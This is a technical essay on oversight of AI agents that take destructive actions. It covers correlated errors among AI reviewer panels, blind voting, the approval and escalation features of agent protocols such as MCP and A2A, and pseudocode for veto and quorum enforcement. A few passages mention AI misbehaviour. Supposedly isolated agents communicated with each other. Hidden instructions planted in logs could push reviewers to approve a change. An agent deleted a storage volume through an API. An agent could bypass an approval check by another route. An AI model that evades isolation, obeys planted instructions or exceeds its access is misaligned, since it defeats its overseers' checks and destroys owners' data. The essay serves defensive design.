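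Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Chen gives a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The test can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on 160 questions from a large exam, and some of their agreement came from flaws in the questions. An organisation testing its own panel should count the unsafe cases that get enough approvals to pass, then check that those cases really are unsafe.

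### Reviewers from different developers

The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two reviewers have error rates *p₁* and *p₂* on unsafe actions and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both approve an unsafe action is

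$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation affects only the second term. If two reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe actions, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate instead would lower it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to judge the claims from the model's internal activity, so the results may not hold for reviewers' written verdicts. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a specific pair is far more informative than checking that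 its models come from different companies.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask each reviewer separately whether the database can be restored without the directory, and whether it cannot. A reviewer that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If two reviewers both do this, they have made the same mistake. The method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors on three of the test sets, using models' written answers and correcting for their tendency to say yes. It misses reviewers that are consistently wrong, such as two agents that both firmly believe the directory holds unfinished backups.

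### The Semantic Quorum Assurance experiment

Most of this evidence comes from questions and puzzles, but in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu tested panels on 500 proposed changes to cloud systems, generated from templates for tasks such as pruning backups and editing access permissions. They labelled 310 changes safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 changes to set the reviewers' weights, adjust their confidence scores and estimate the correlations between them. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes among the other 400, each run five times, for a total of 1,250 safe trials and 600 unsafe ones.

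The rule first gives each change a risk score, based on factors such as how much it affects, whether it is reversible and how much information is missing. Riskier changes get larger panels, of up to seven reviewers, and stricter conditions. A change passes only if it meets three main requirements:

- **Diversity:** no two reviewers on the panel have an estimated error correlation above a limit, and the panel has enough different models and roles.
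- **Weighted approval:** each approval counts as the reviewer's weight times its calibrated confidence, and the total reaches a quota.
- **No veto:** no reviewer in a critical role, such as security or recovery, rejects the change with confidence above a set level.

The enforcement point also checks that the selected reviewers signed their votes, and that they judged this exact request and the current state of the system.

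| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written policies | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full rule | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full rule without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full rule without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full rule without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full rule with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

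The same-model panel approved slightly more unsafe changes than the single agent, although the difference is within the margin of error. This result is expected if the panel's reviewers judge changes in much the same way. But the panel used a compact, fast model, while the full rule could also use two frontier models, so some of the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% probably comes from weaker reviewers.

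Similar caution applies to the single-agent figure, because that agent was reviewing its own proposal. A separate, capable reviewer told to look for recovery problems might have done much better than 18.5%, but the experiment did not include one.

In the last four rows, removing vetoes or confidence weighting did less harm than removing diversity or giving every reviewer a generic role. What the reviewers looked for seems to have mattered more than how their votes were combined.

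Vetoes were still worthwhile if an unsafe approval does more than 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. In 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, they would prevent about 3.4 unsafe approvals and add about 50 false rejections. The whole process typically added a delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds and cost up to about eight cents.

The 0.3% figure is about 2 of 600 trials, which cover only 120 scenarios, each run five times. Repeating a scenario shows how consistent the panel is but adds little evidence about other scenarios. He and Yu give a 95% interval of 0 to 0.8%. Even if the panel had rejected all 120 unsafe changes every time, its false approval rate on similar changes could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

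He and Yu also wrote the scenarios, defined what counted as unsafe and checked the labels themselves. They tuned the rule on changes from the same collection. A real system will contain hazards that match none of the templates, and the panel's performance on those is unknown.

Finally, they simulated what would happen if the reviewers' errors were more or less correlated.

| Correlation | Full rule, unsafe approved | Same-model panel, unsafe approved |
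|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

The full rule performs well until the correlation is high, but the middle rows may be too optimistic. The simulation uses a statistical model to generate joint failures from pairwise correlations, and the same kind of model underestimated joint failures by about half in Chen's mathematics test. Even under full correlation, the rule's 8.4% is lower than the single agent's 18.5%. This is probably because the simulation keeps each reviewer's own error rate, so the weaker reviewers share all of the strongest one's mistakes without raising its error rate to theirs.

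### Voting or discussion

Reviewers could discuss a request before deciding, so that one might correct the others. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for three agents to settle on an answer. In the four voting methods, the agents discussed the question for three rounds, then voted for one answer, ranked the answers, divided points among them, or approved as many as they liked. In the three consensus methods, they talked until a majority, two-thirds or all of them agreed. The table shows the average scores for each group of methods on six tests, excluding approval voting.

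| Test | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions and voting suits reasoning. Two of the three reasoning tests support the claim about voting, but the methods tied on the third, StrategyQA. The agents were also copies of one small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

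Two of the findings seem more relevant to review panels. Approval voting reached no decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer, which led to ties. A reviewer may also approve too readily if asked only whether a deletion may go ahead. Making it choose between "the database can be restored without this directory" and "it cannot" makes automatic approval less likely.

Longer discussion slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it. Discussions can also stall, as many did in a 2026 experiment by Berdoz and colleagues.

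None of these scores measures how safe a panel's approvals are. A benchmark usually counts every wrong answer equally, so a panel can score high and still approve a few very harmful actions. Most benchmark questions also include the information needed to answer them, whereas a request to delete a directory may leave out the fact that determines whether deleting it is safe.

The reading test comes closest to that situation because some of its questions have no answer in the text. Consensus did better than voting on those questions, and stricter consensus did better still, although voting scored higher on the test overall. An organisation choosing its decision rule by overall score would have picked the method that was worse at recognising missing evidence.

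### Conformity and blind voting

Reviewers who see each other's votes may copy them. Suppose the five reviewers vote in turn, all five must approve, and the last three follow the first two whenever those two agree. The first two both wrongly approve 4% of unsafe actions, so 4% pass, compared with 0.03% if all five had judged independently. The record would show five approvals even though only two reviewers had assessed the request. Copying also reduces false rejections from 41% to 19%, because a safe action now needs only two independent approvals.

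Copying can be reasonable for each reviewer. A reviewer that trusts its colleagues as much as itself should give two approvals more weight than its own mild doubt. But if it then hides that doubt, later reviewers cannot take it into account.

Blind voting prevents this by keeping every verdict secret until all reviewers have answered or time runs out. The secrecy has to cover running totals and remarks such as "three of five have approved". In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, each reviewer works in its own isolated container with a read-only copy of the information it needs. The container's only network access is a controlled connection to the model, and the system destroys the container after the vote.

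Isolation also needs checking, since the evaluator METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

Blind voting prevents reviewers from learning from each other. If the recovery agent has just seen a test restore fail, the others should know. One compromise is to collect blind verdicts first, then share the evidence and hold a second vote, keeping both sets of votes on record. Kaesberg and colleagues found some support for this order, as having every agent draft its own answer before any discussion improved results by up to 3.3%. For destructive actions, the second vote could allow reviewers to withdraw an approval but not an objection, so that no one could be persuaded during discussion to drop an objection to a deletion. This would make false rejections more common.

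Blind voting removes only the errors that come from copying. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* answered separately, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.39. Separate models can make the same mistake because their training was similar or because they all read the same misleading file.

An attacker can exploit that shared file. He and Yu warn that someone could hide instructions to approve a change inside the logs or parameters that reviewers have to read. They expect an attack designed for one model to work less well on others, but they did not measure this. If someone writes a request to fool the whole panel, the reviewers' mistakes could be much more correlated than estimates from ordinary mistakes suggest. A program that tries the restore and reports only whether it worked would not be affected by the hidden instructions, because it doesn't read the log.

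## Why agent protocols leave decision rules out of their core

A company that wants blind votes, vetoes or a human-required rule for its agents usually has to build them itself. Agents from different developers work together through protocols, which are shared formats and procedures for messages, and most protocols do not specify how to combine approvals. The database agent might use one protocol to send its delete command to a storage tool and another to hand the whole job to a storage provider's agent. Neither protocol determines whether three approvals are enough or whether the security agent can block the deletion.

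### A comparison of five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five specifications as they stood in June 2026. They looked for six things:

- **Membership:** ways to admit participants to a group, remove them and give them roles.
- **Deliberation:** a structured way to challenge claims and answer challenges.
- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences, with quorums and rounds.
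- **Dissent preservation:** a guarantee that minority positions stay in the final record.
- **Human escalation:** conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person.
- **Audit:** a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision.

A protocol earned two points for fully supporting an item and one for partly supporting it, so the maximum was 12.

| Protocol | Purpose | Partly supports | Score |
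|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Lets agents use tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents delegate tasks to each other | Membership | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Structures messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Routes messages between agents | Nothing | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Records agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

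No protocol fully supports any of the six items, and voting, dissent preservation and human escalation are absent from all five.

The scores cover only what a specification defines, not what a developer could build with it. An A2A message can carry a vote, but the protocol treats it as ordinary content. It does not require another company's software to count the vote, keep it secret until everyone has answered, or discard it if the voter is not on the panel.

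The totals are low partly because the test measures support for group decisions, which the protocols' designers were not trying to provide, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge. Adding up the points also gives a record of dissent the same weight as escalation to a human. Preserving the security agent's objection would have given the company a record of the warning but would not have saved its restore points. A veto could have saved them, but vetoes are not among the six items.

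Kang and Diponegoro's example shows how hard it is to standardise a decision rule. Five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements, and the decision goes to a vice-president if their average confidence is below 0.6. If all five confidently misread a directory name, the average stays high and the decision never reaches the vice-president. The average could also hide one agent's serious doubts.

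They describe governance as a missing layer above existing protocols such as MCP and A2A, rather than a part of them, and warn that without a shared standard every application will invent its own incompatible version. They therefore disagree with the designers of small protocols mainly about whether anyone should standardise decision rules, and less about whether the rules belong in a message format.

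They also report that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A. That may no longer be true, since T-Systems declares an A2A extension called "governed execution" on its agent platform and marks it as required. However, this is one company's extension and not a shared standard.

### MCP and A2A since the comparison

A month later, MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). MCP had received its one point for audit partly because sessions kept track of a connection, so that point is now harder to justify. The revision also moved experimental support for tasks from the core to an official extension. Kang and Diponegoro had estimated that the governance gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months, but so far MCP's core has been losing features.

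MCP recommends human oversight of tool calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, and applications should show confirmation prompts. The same page states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". In internet standards, a capitalised SHOULD, unlike a capitalised MUST, allows an implementer to depart from the recommendation for a good reason.

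The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sounds stricter, stating that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats the word as a formal requirement only when it is in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An application could therefore delete the backup directory without asking anyone and break no formal requirement to ask.

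A2A deserves a higher score for human escalation. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent has been able to pause a task and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that if another agent assigned the task, it can pause its own task too, passing the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A does not define when an agent must ask, but it provides a way to reach a person, which is half of Kang and Diponegoro's definition. Partial credit would raise A2A's total from one to two. The finding that MCP and A2A have no voting rules still holds.

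The current A2A draft, which AGNTCY quotes, "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of an approval. It does prohibit agents from treating the pause itself as permission, and from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. Without such a provision, an agent whose owner approves deleting one directory cannot assume it may delete the next.

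### Protocols that include more of the rule

SW4RM (2026) calls its core "intentionally minimal" and leaves the rules for quorums and missing votes to an optional extension, SW4-001. A developer can claim to support only the core, the core with that extension, or a "production-ready" set that adds extensions for timeouts and monitoring.

SW4RM's *RFC* (2026) does include the scores, approval thresholds and escalation triggers discussed earlier in its core, but it leaves open how many votes are enough for a decision.

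SW4RM even has a human-required rule in its core, under which a person must explicitly approve any tool that runs with full system privileges. But a later sentence only recommends escalating requests for such privileges, and it exempts tools that a policy has approved in advance. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether advance approval in a configuration file satisfies the rule.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) addresses a different situation, in which agents belong to different people or organisations and nobody is in charge of them all. Suppose two engineers' agents want to change the same file. Each agent announces its plan, and a coordinating program reports the overlap before either starts work. The coordinator accepts a decision on the conflict only from participants with the right role. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator refuses new changes to the file.

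MPAC has six stated goals:

- Systems from different developers can work together.
- Agents announce their plans before acting.
- The record shows what each participant knew at the time.
- Conflicts have a standard, explicit form.
- People can override automated decisions.
- Developers can add extensions.

MPAC explicitly leaves open how to transport messages, how to detect conflicts and which security framework to use, and it is not meant to replace MCP, A2A or version control. It standardises who may decide and what happens until they do, but not how a group should vote. Qian and colleagues require human override only in the stricter of two profiles, and only for designated kinds of conflict.

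The *Multi-Agent Coordination Protocol* (MACP) standardises quorum as one of five modes for reaching binding decisions, so organisations don't all have to use it. Agents can make these decisions only inside a session with a defined beginning and end. The quorum mode uses thresholds for approval and rejection. The other modes cover proposals with votes, negotiation, delegated tasks and the transfer of responsibility.

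BIAN, a standards body for the banking industry, goes furthest. In the Agent Governance Protocol, which BIAN's *Architecture* describes, every consequential action must pass through six stages:

1. Register the task, including who is liable for it.
2. Gather evidence and classify how far to trust it.
3. Assess the likely impact.
4. Check the written policies.
5. Obtain approval for a high-risk action.
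6. Execute the action and record it.

Under BIAN, an action stops if a required record is missing or invalid. This is stricter than MCP or A2A, but it is not a human-required rule, since the approval can come from a "governance role" instead of a person. BIAN also builds ethical ideas into the impact assessment, including the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's test of judging an arrangement without knowing one's own place in it. Banks may be able to agree on this much because they face similar regulators, but the users of a general-purpose protocol probably could not.

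| Protocol | What the protocol specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A recommendation that a person can deny tool calls | Whether and how to ask |
| A2A | A way to pause a task and request authorisation | Who decides and what the answer covers |
| SW4RM | Scores, thresholds and triggers for escalation | Threshold values, and quorums unless the extension is in use |
| MPAC | Who may settle a conflict, and a freeze if nobody does | How to detect conflicts and how to vote |
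| MACP | Five modes, including quorum | Which mode to use |
| BIAN's protocol | A fixed sequence of checks, with approval for high-risk actions | Whether a person or a governance role approves |

### The case for a small core

The idea of leaving rules out of a system's core is much older than AI agents. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra*, a 1975 paper by Roy Levin and colleagues, describes an operating system built at Carnegie Mellon University. Hydra's kernel, the part on which every program depended, supplied mechanisms for sharing the processor and memory. Programs outside the kernel set most of the sharing policies, so different groups of users could have different policies on the same machine. Similarly, the core of an agent protocol can supply a mechanism for holding a deletion until a decision arrives and leave out policies such as requiring four approvals out of five.

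This separation is attractive because organisations need different rules. A company guarding its only restore points may want a fourth approval even if that blocks many more safe requests, while a shop whose agents write product descriptions may not. Legal requirements also vary by use. The EU AI Act will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but that requirement does not apply to backups. A protocol that fixed one threshold would be wrong for most of its users, but it could still give the threshold a standard place in a message and let each organisation set the value.

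Another premise is that decision rules need to change faster than protocols can. MCP's new policy requires at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a guarantee of stability for companies that build on MCP, but it would also keep a bad decision rule in the protocol for at least a year after the decision to retire it. By contrast, He and Yu suggest remeasuring reviewers' error rates about every 30 days.

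Writing a decision rule into a protocol's core can lock in a weak safeguard. If MCP had required a person to confirm every tool call when it launched in late 2024, the rule could have forced developers to keep asking people about routine commands even after they had found something better. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

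But the parts of a decision rule that change quickly are mostly its settings, such as the numbers and the lists of reviewers. Thresholds, weights and vetoes are older than computers, and agents' reviewers will probably still be approving, rejecting and abstaining in ten years. MCP's message format has been less stable, and it lost its sessions less than two years after the protocol appeared. Rapid change justifies keeping the settings out of the core, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the basic forms of a vote.

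The most technical premise is that a message format cannot establish whether a reviewer is human, competent or independent. In the July version of MCP, a tool can ask the user for information before it finishes a call, and the reply contains a field with the value "accept". That field looks the same whether the user studied the request, clicked without reading it or had a script answer. MPAC has a similar limit. When Qian and colleagues demonstrated escalation to an arbiter, they used a third AI agent instructed to act like a judge, and its decision was valid under the protocol.

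A digital signature can show that a particular key signed an approval for a particular action, but it can't show that five reviewers would make different mistakes. AGNTCY makes a similar point about the signed badges it issues to agents. These show who published an agent's identity, but each organisation must still decide whether to trust the issuer.

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark gave the general form of this argument in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. Their main example is copying a file between computers. Even if the network never corrupts data, a disk or program at either end might introduce an error, so the receiving application has to check the finished file anyway.

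"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers relied on checks that covered each link of a network. A faulty computer between the links occasionally swapped bytes while copying data in its memory, where the checks didn't apply. This corrupted source code for an operating system, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings. An agent protocol could likewise deliver five approvals perfectly even though all five reviewers had misread a directory's name. Only the organisation that runs the panel can test the reviewers or check that a database can be restored.

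In making the end-to-end argument, Saltzer and colleagues accept that a network can usefully provide an incomplete version of a function to improve performance. By similar reasoning, a protocol could reject an approval that has expired or applies to a different action, as long as nobody treats passing that check as evidence that the reviewer was right.

Finally, a small core is easier to adopt. Kang and Diponegoro count more than 1,000 community integrations for MCP, and all those developers would have to build and test each requirement in the core. Governance adds a lot of work. MPAC has 21 message types, and its two reference implementations total about 6,400 lines of code. They also needed 66 tests for attempts to evade the rules. In early drafts of MPAC, a participant could declare itself an arbiter and approve its own decisions.

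There is little evidence that MCP became popular because it was small, since Anthropic's backing and an early start would also explain its popularity. The number of integrations is also a poor measure of a safeguard's success. A thousand tools that agents can call without review may put the backup volume at more risk than fifty that require review.

### When nobody supplies the missing rule

The case for leaving decision rules out of a protocol assumes that someone else will add them. If nobody does, the action is usually allowed. A developer who connects the database agent to a storage tool through MCP gets working deletion first, and has to do extra work to add a veto or an approval prompt. Deletions can therefore go ahead without review even if the developer never decided that they should.

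A core can prevent this without choosing a voting rule. A2A's instruction that a pause is not permission and MPAC's freeze on disputed files are two examples. In both, the lack of a decision does not authorise the action, no matter who was supposed to decide. This requirement should apply only to actions that someone has marked as needing approval. Applying it to every tool call would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading.

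Recommendations are also a weak remedy. Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires (MUST) servers, the programs that provide tools, to "implement proper access controls", but only recommends (SHOULD) that the applications calling them ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. A protocol can require a safeguard and leave its details open, as MCP does for servers and as A2A does when it requires an authorisation check on every operation but lets each agent define its own rules. A company can make a recommendation binding through its contracts, but an outsider still cannot infer from "supports MCP" that anyone reviews deletions.

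The difficulty is greatest when an approval has to cross from one organisation to another. Suppose a storage provider's agent will carry out the deletion, and the database owner has approved it. The provider needs to know who approved, what exactly they approved and whether the approval is still valid. Because A2A leaves these matters open, the two companies have to agree on their own format. If every pair among *n* organisations did this separately, they would need

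$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

agreements, which is 45 for ten organisations and 1,225 for fifty. With a shared format, each organisation would have to implement it only once.

Two pieces of work address the problem. AGNTCY sketches a short-lived signed approval that names the agents, the task, the permitted action and its target. Its identity service does not issue such approvals yet. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets an agent ask for signed credentials during a task. The storage provider's agent could use it to ask for proof that the person approving the deletion is the database owner.

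Neither would require the organisations to share a decision rule. The provider could accept the owner's approval as one input and still apply its own veto. But conflicts between the two sets of rules would remain, and somebody would have to decide which prevails. Hydra's designers faced a similar problem, and described their kernel as "almost" entirely mechanism because it still had to arbitrate when different users' policies competed for the same hardware.

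The need for a shared format for approvals seems to be the best argument for standardising more than MCP and A2A do now. An organisation can write its own veto rule if the protocol lacks one, but it needs other companies' cooperation before their software can process its approvals.

Leaving decision rules out of a protocol may also benefit some parties more than others. In *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), David Clark and colleagues observe that the internet's users, companies and governments want conflicting things. They advise designers to let the outcome vary from place to place and to keep disputed matters separate from the rest of the design. This advice supports leaving decision rules to each organisation. But they also argue that no design is neutral, because the choices and interfaces that designers include affect who gets their way.

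MCP doesn't set a rule for whether to ask a person, so the application's developer decides. The developer has less to lose than the owner of the storage tool, who bears the loss if a deletion is wrong but can't tell from an ordinary tool call whether anyone was asked. The July revision also shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026). A large company may have a team for that work, but a small one may not know it is now responsible for it.

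### Mandatory to implement, optional to use

The IETF faced a similar choice over security in internet standards. Some networks needed encryption, while others were closed to outsiders or too slow for the extra processing. In 2002 Jeffrey Schiller set out the IETF's answer in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*. Developers must build strong security into their implementations, but the people who deploy them may turn it off. If developers could leave it out, an organisation that needed security might buy a product that lacked it.

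Requiring support also makes it easier for different products to work together. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, normally requires every implementation to support one specific set of encryption algorithms. Two parties may use a different set, but they have at least that one in common. The IETF often lists such algorithms in a separate document so it can replace a weak one without rewriting the protocol. Listing required decision rules separately would also answer much of the worry that they would become outdated inside a core.

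The equivalent for agents would be to require every implementation to be able to hold an action, send it for a decision and refuse it if no valid approval arrives. Each organisation would then choose which actions to hold and which rule to apply. SW4-001 takes this approach to quorums. Conforming software must support them, and each organisation chooses the settings. But SW4-001 is optional, so SW4RM requires quorum support only from developers who claim conformance with SW4-001.

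A2A lets individual agents do this by marking an extension as required, which means a client must understand it and comply. The storage provider could require an approval extension for its deletion service without waiting for others to adopt one. This protects the backup volume only if every route to it passes through that agent. If the database agent also has a password for the storage system, it can bypass the extension.

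The IETF once required every device using IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, to support a security protocol called IPsec. In 2011 it reduced this to a recommendation, partly because some devices were too limited to support it and many applications used other kinds of security. Requiring all agent software to support voting could be too broad in the same way, since a weather tool has no need for it. It would make more sense to require approval support only from software that can take destructive actions.

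Even if a protocol requires products to support a hold for risky actions, a product could ship with the hold switched off, and many customers would never turn it on. For actions that destroy data, the hold should be on until the data's owner disables it, and the agent requesting the action should not be able to change that setting.

A conformance test could check most of this automatically. The tester would request a protected deletion without an approval, then with an expired approval, and then with an approval for a different directory. The software should refuse all three requests. The organisation would have to test whether the person who gives a valid approval has read the request, using planted cases like those described earlier.

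## Adding decision rules on top of a protocol

A protocol's core can leave thresholds, weights and vetoes to each organisation, but those rules depend on the information in the protocol's messages. For example, software can refuse an expired approval, or one for a different directory, only if the approval includes a deadline and identifies the directory.

### What the core has to carry

| The core carries | In the running example | What can go wrong without it |
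|---|---|---|
| A fixed identifier for the exact action | A hash of the delete command, volume and directory | An approval for one directory works for another |
| Typed verdicts | Approve, reject or abstain | One program reads "fine, but check the restore points" as approval and another as an objection |
| Authenticated reviewers and roles | A signature from a key registered to the security agent | The database agent casts security's vote |
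| A pending state with a deadline | "Waiting until 18:00" | Software treats silence as permission, or waits forever |
| The policy version | A hash of the rule in force | Someone counts the approvals under a weaker rule |
| A record that keeps dissent | Security's rejection and its reason | The owner sees three approvals and no objection |
| An enforcement point that no one can skip | A check inside the storage system | The agent deletes the directory by another route |

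The first six are data that messages and records can hold. A protocol can require the seventh, but the organisation has to build it.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one character of the data changes the hash. Two programs can write the same request with the fields in a different order and get different hashes, so the protocol also has to specify one way of writing requests. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the draft that EP-QUORUM builds on, puts requests into a standard form before computing the hash.

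A pending request needs a defined list of possible outcomes. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) lists approved, denied, expired, cancelled and failed, plus "partial" for bundles of requests with mixed results. Developers may add other statuses, but software that receives a status it doesn't recognize must treat the request as not approved.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

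An organisation can change its decision rule without rebuilding its storage system if the component that makes decisions is separate from the one that enforces them. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between the two components, so neither depends on how the other works internally.

McGuinness's profile, which the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group is developing, adds approvals to that exchange. The OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. The decision component refuses, but marks the refusal as one that an approval could change. The agent keeps a reference to the pending request while a manager considers it. If the manager approves, the decision component evaluates the payment again under current policy, with the approval as one input. It can still refuse, for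 example if the policy has since changed.

None of this helps if an agent can reach the data another way. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted a volume through the API of the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API too.

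Schrock distinguishes three strengths of enforcement. In the strongest, the system that holds the data checks the approvals. In the middle one, a layer between the agent and the data checks them, and anyone who controls that layer's code can bypass it. In the weakest, the software only keeps records. Products must declare which one they use, although the draft's own reference implementation does not do so yet.

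The storage system should make the check for the backup volume, and the database agent should have no password or token that works without that check.

### The backup request, layer by layer

The policy below gives the security and recovery agents a veto and requires approval from at least four of the five agents and from the database owner. It runs after the agents' voting closes, counts only verdicts with valid signatures, and records a missing verdict as an abstention.

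```
decide(request, verdicts, owner):
    if request.policy_hash != hash(current_policy):  return REJECT
    if now > request.deadline:                       return REJECT
    if verdicts.security == REJECT:                  return REJECT    # veto
    if verdicts.recovery == REJECT:                  return REJECT    # veto
    if count(verdicts, APPROVE) < 4:                 return REJECT    # threshold
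    if owner == NO_ANSWER:                           return ESCALATE  # human-required
    return owner                                     # APPROVE or REJECT

enforce(operation, request):
    if hash(operation) != request.action_hash:       refuse
    if decision(request) != APPROVE:                 refuse
    if not mark_used(request.id):                    refuse
    run(operation)
```

The request to delete "active" passes through the layers like this:

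1. The database agent submits the request. A gateway writes it in standard form, computes the hash, adds the policy version and a deadline, and marks it as pending.
2. The protocol delivers the request to the five agents, which vote without seeing each other's verdicts. Planning, cost and reliability approve, security rejects, and recovery does not answer.
3. The decision component runs `decide`, which returns "reject" because of security's veto.
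4. The storage system has no approval, so the directory stays where it is.
5. The record keeps all four verdicts, security's reason and the recovery agent's silence.

Suppose the database agent then asks to delete a different directory, which holds copies of an old test database. All five agents approve, so `decide` returns "escalate" and the request goes to the owner, who approves it. The storage system checks that the operation matches the hash, gets the current outcome from the decision component, marks the request as used and deletes the directory. If the system crashes after marking the request but before deleting the directory, the directory survives and the agent has to ask again. If it deleted the directory first, a crash before it marked the request could leave an approval that can be used again.

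Running `decide` on all 243 sets of agent verdicts sends nine to the owner, and in one of those nine the recovery agent has not answered. The owner could then approve a deletion that nobody has tested against a restore. Changing the recovery line to `if verdicts.recovery != APPROVE` prevents this, and only the other eight sets reach the owner.

The policy also treats a veto as final. A company that wants the owner to be able to lift a veto, as suggested earlier for this volume, would send the owner both the request and the objection at that line.

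### EP-QUORUM

One owner's approval may not be enough to delete backups. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes a control that requires "dual authorization for the deletion or destruction" of whatever backup information the organisation specifies (reproduced in SPARTA's *CP-9(7)*). The accompanying guidance, in myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, calls for two people with the expertise to judge the deletion and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

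EP-QUORUM, an individual Internet-Draft by Schrock whose latest version dates from September 2026, specifies how software can check such a rule. It covers approvals from people only. The organisation lists the eligible people and their roles, and sets how many must approve, how close together and whether in a fixed order. A set of approvals passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- The policy is well formed, and every signature is valid.
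- Every approval contains the hash of the same action.
- Every approver is on the list, in the role claimed.
- The approvers are different people, and none of them requested the action.
- No two approvals use the same key.
- There are enough approvals, and all fall within a set time of the first, 15 minutes by default.
- If order matters, the approvals follow the order of the list.

The 15-minute default limits how long an attacker has to compromise the remaining approvers once the first has signed. It works when both approvers are at their desks, but if the second is on a plane, the first has to sign again later.

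The draft's two modes can't express every simple rule. Suppose the list contains the owner, a deputy and the head of operations, and two must approve. In the unordered mode, the deputy and the head of operations can approve a deletion without the owner. In the ordered mode, the first two people on the list must approve, so the head of operations can't replace the deputy. A company that wants to require the owner and either of the others has to add its own check.

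The order of signatures is also hard to prove. In earlier versions of the draft, each approval contained a hash of the text that the previous person was going to sign, so someone could prepare all the texts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse and present them in the right order. In the new version's strict mode, each person signs a hash of the previous person's finished approval, including the signature, which doesn't exist until the previous person has signed. This still doesn't show that each person looked at the previous approval.

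Schrock recommends showing earlier decisions to later approvers when the stakes are high, partly because a dishonest coordinator could otherwise give each approver a different description of the action. But later approvers may then copy earlier ones. For the backup volume, it would be safer to hide the first approver's decision from the second and have the storage system check that both approved the same description.

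### Why a satisfied quorum is only evidence

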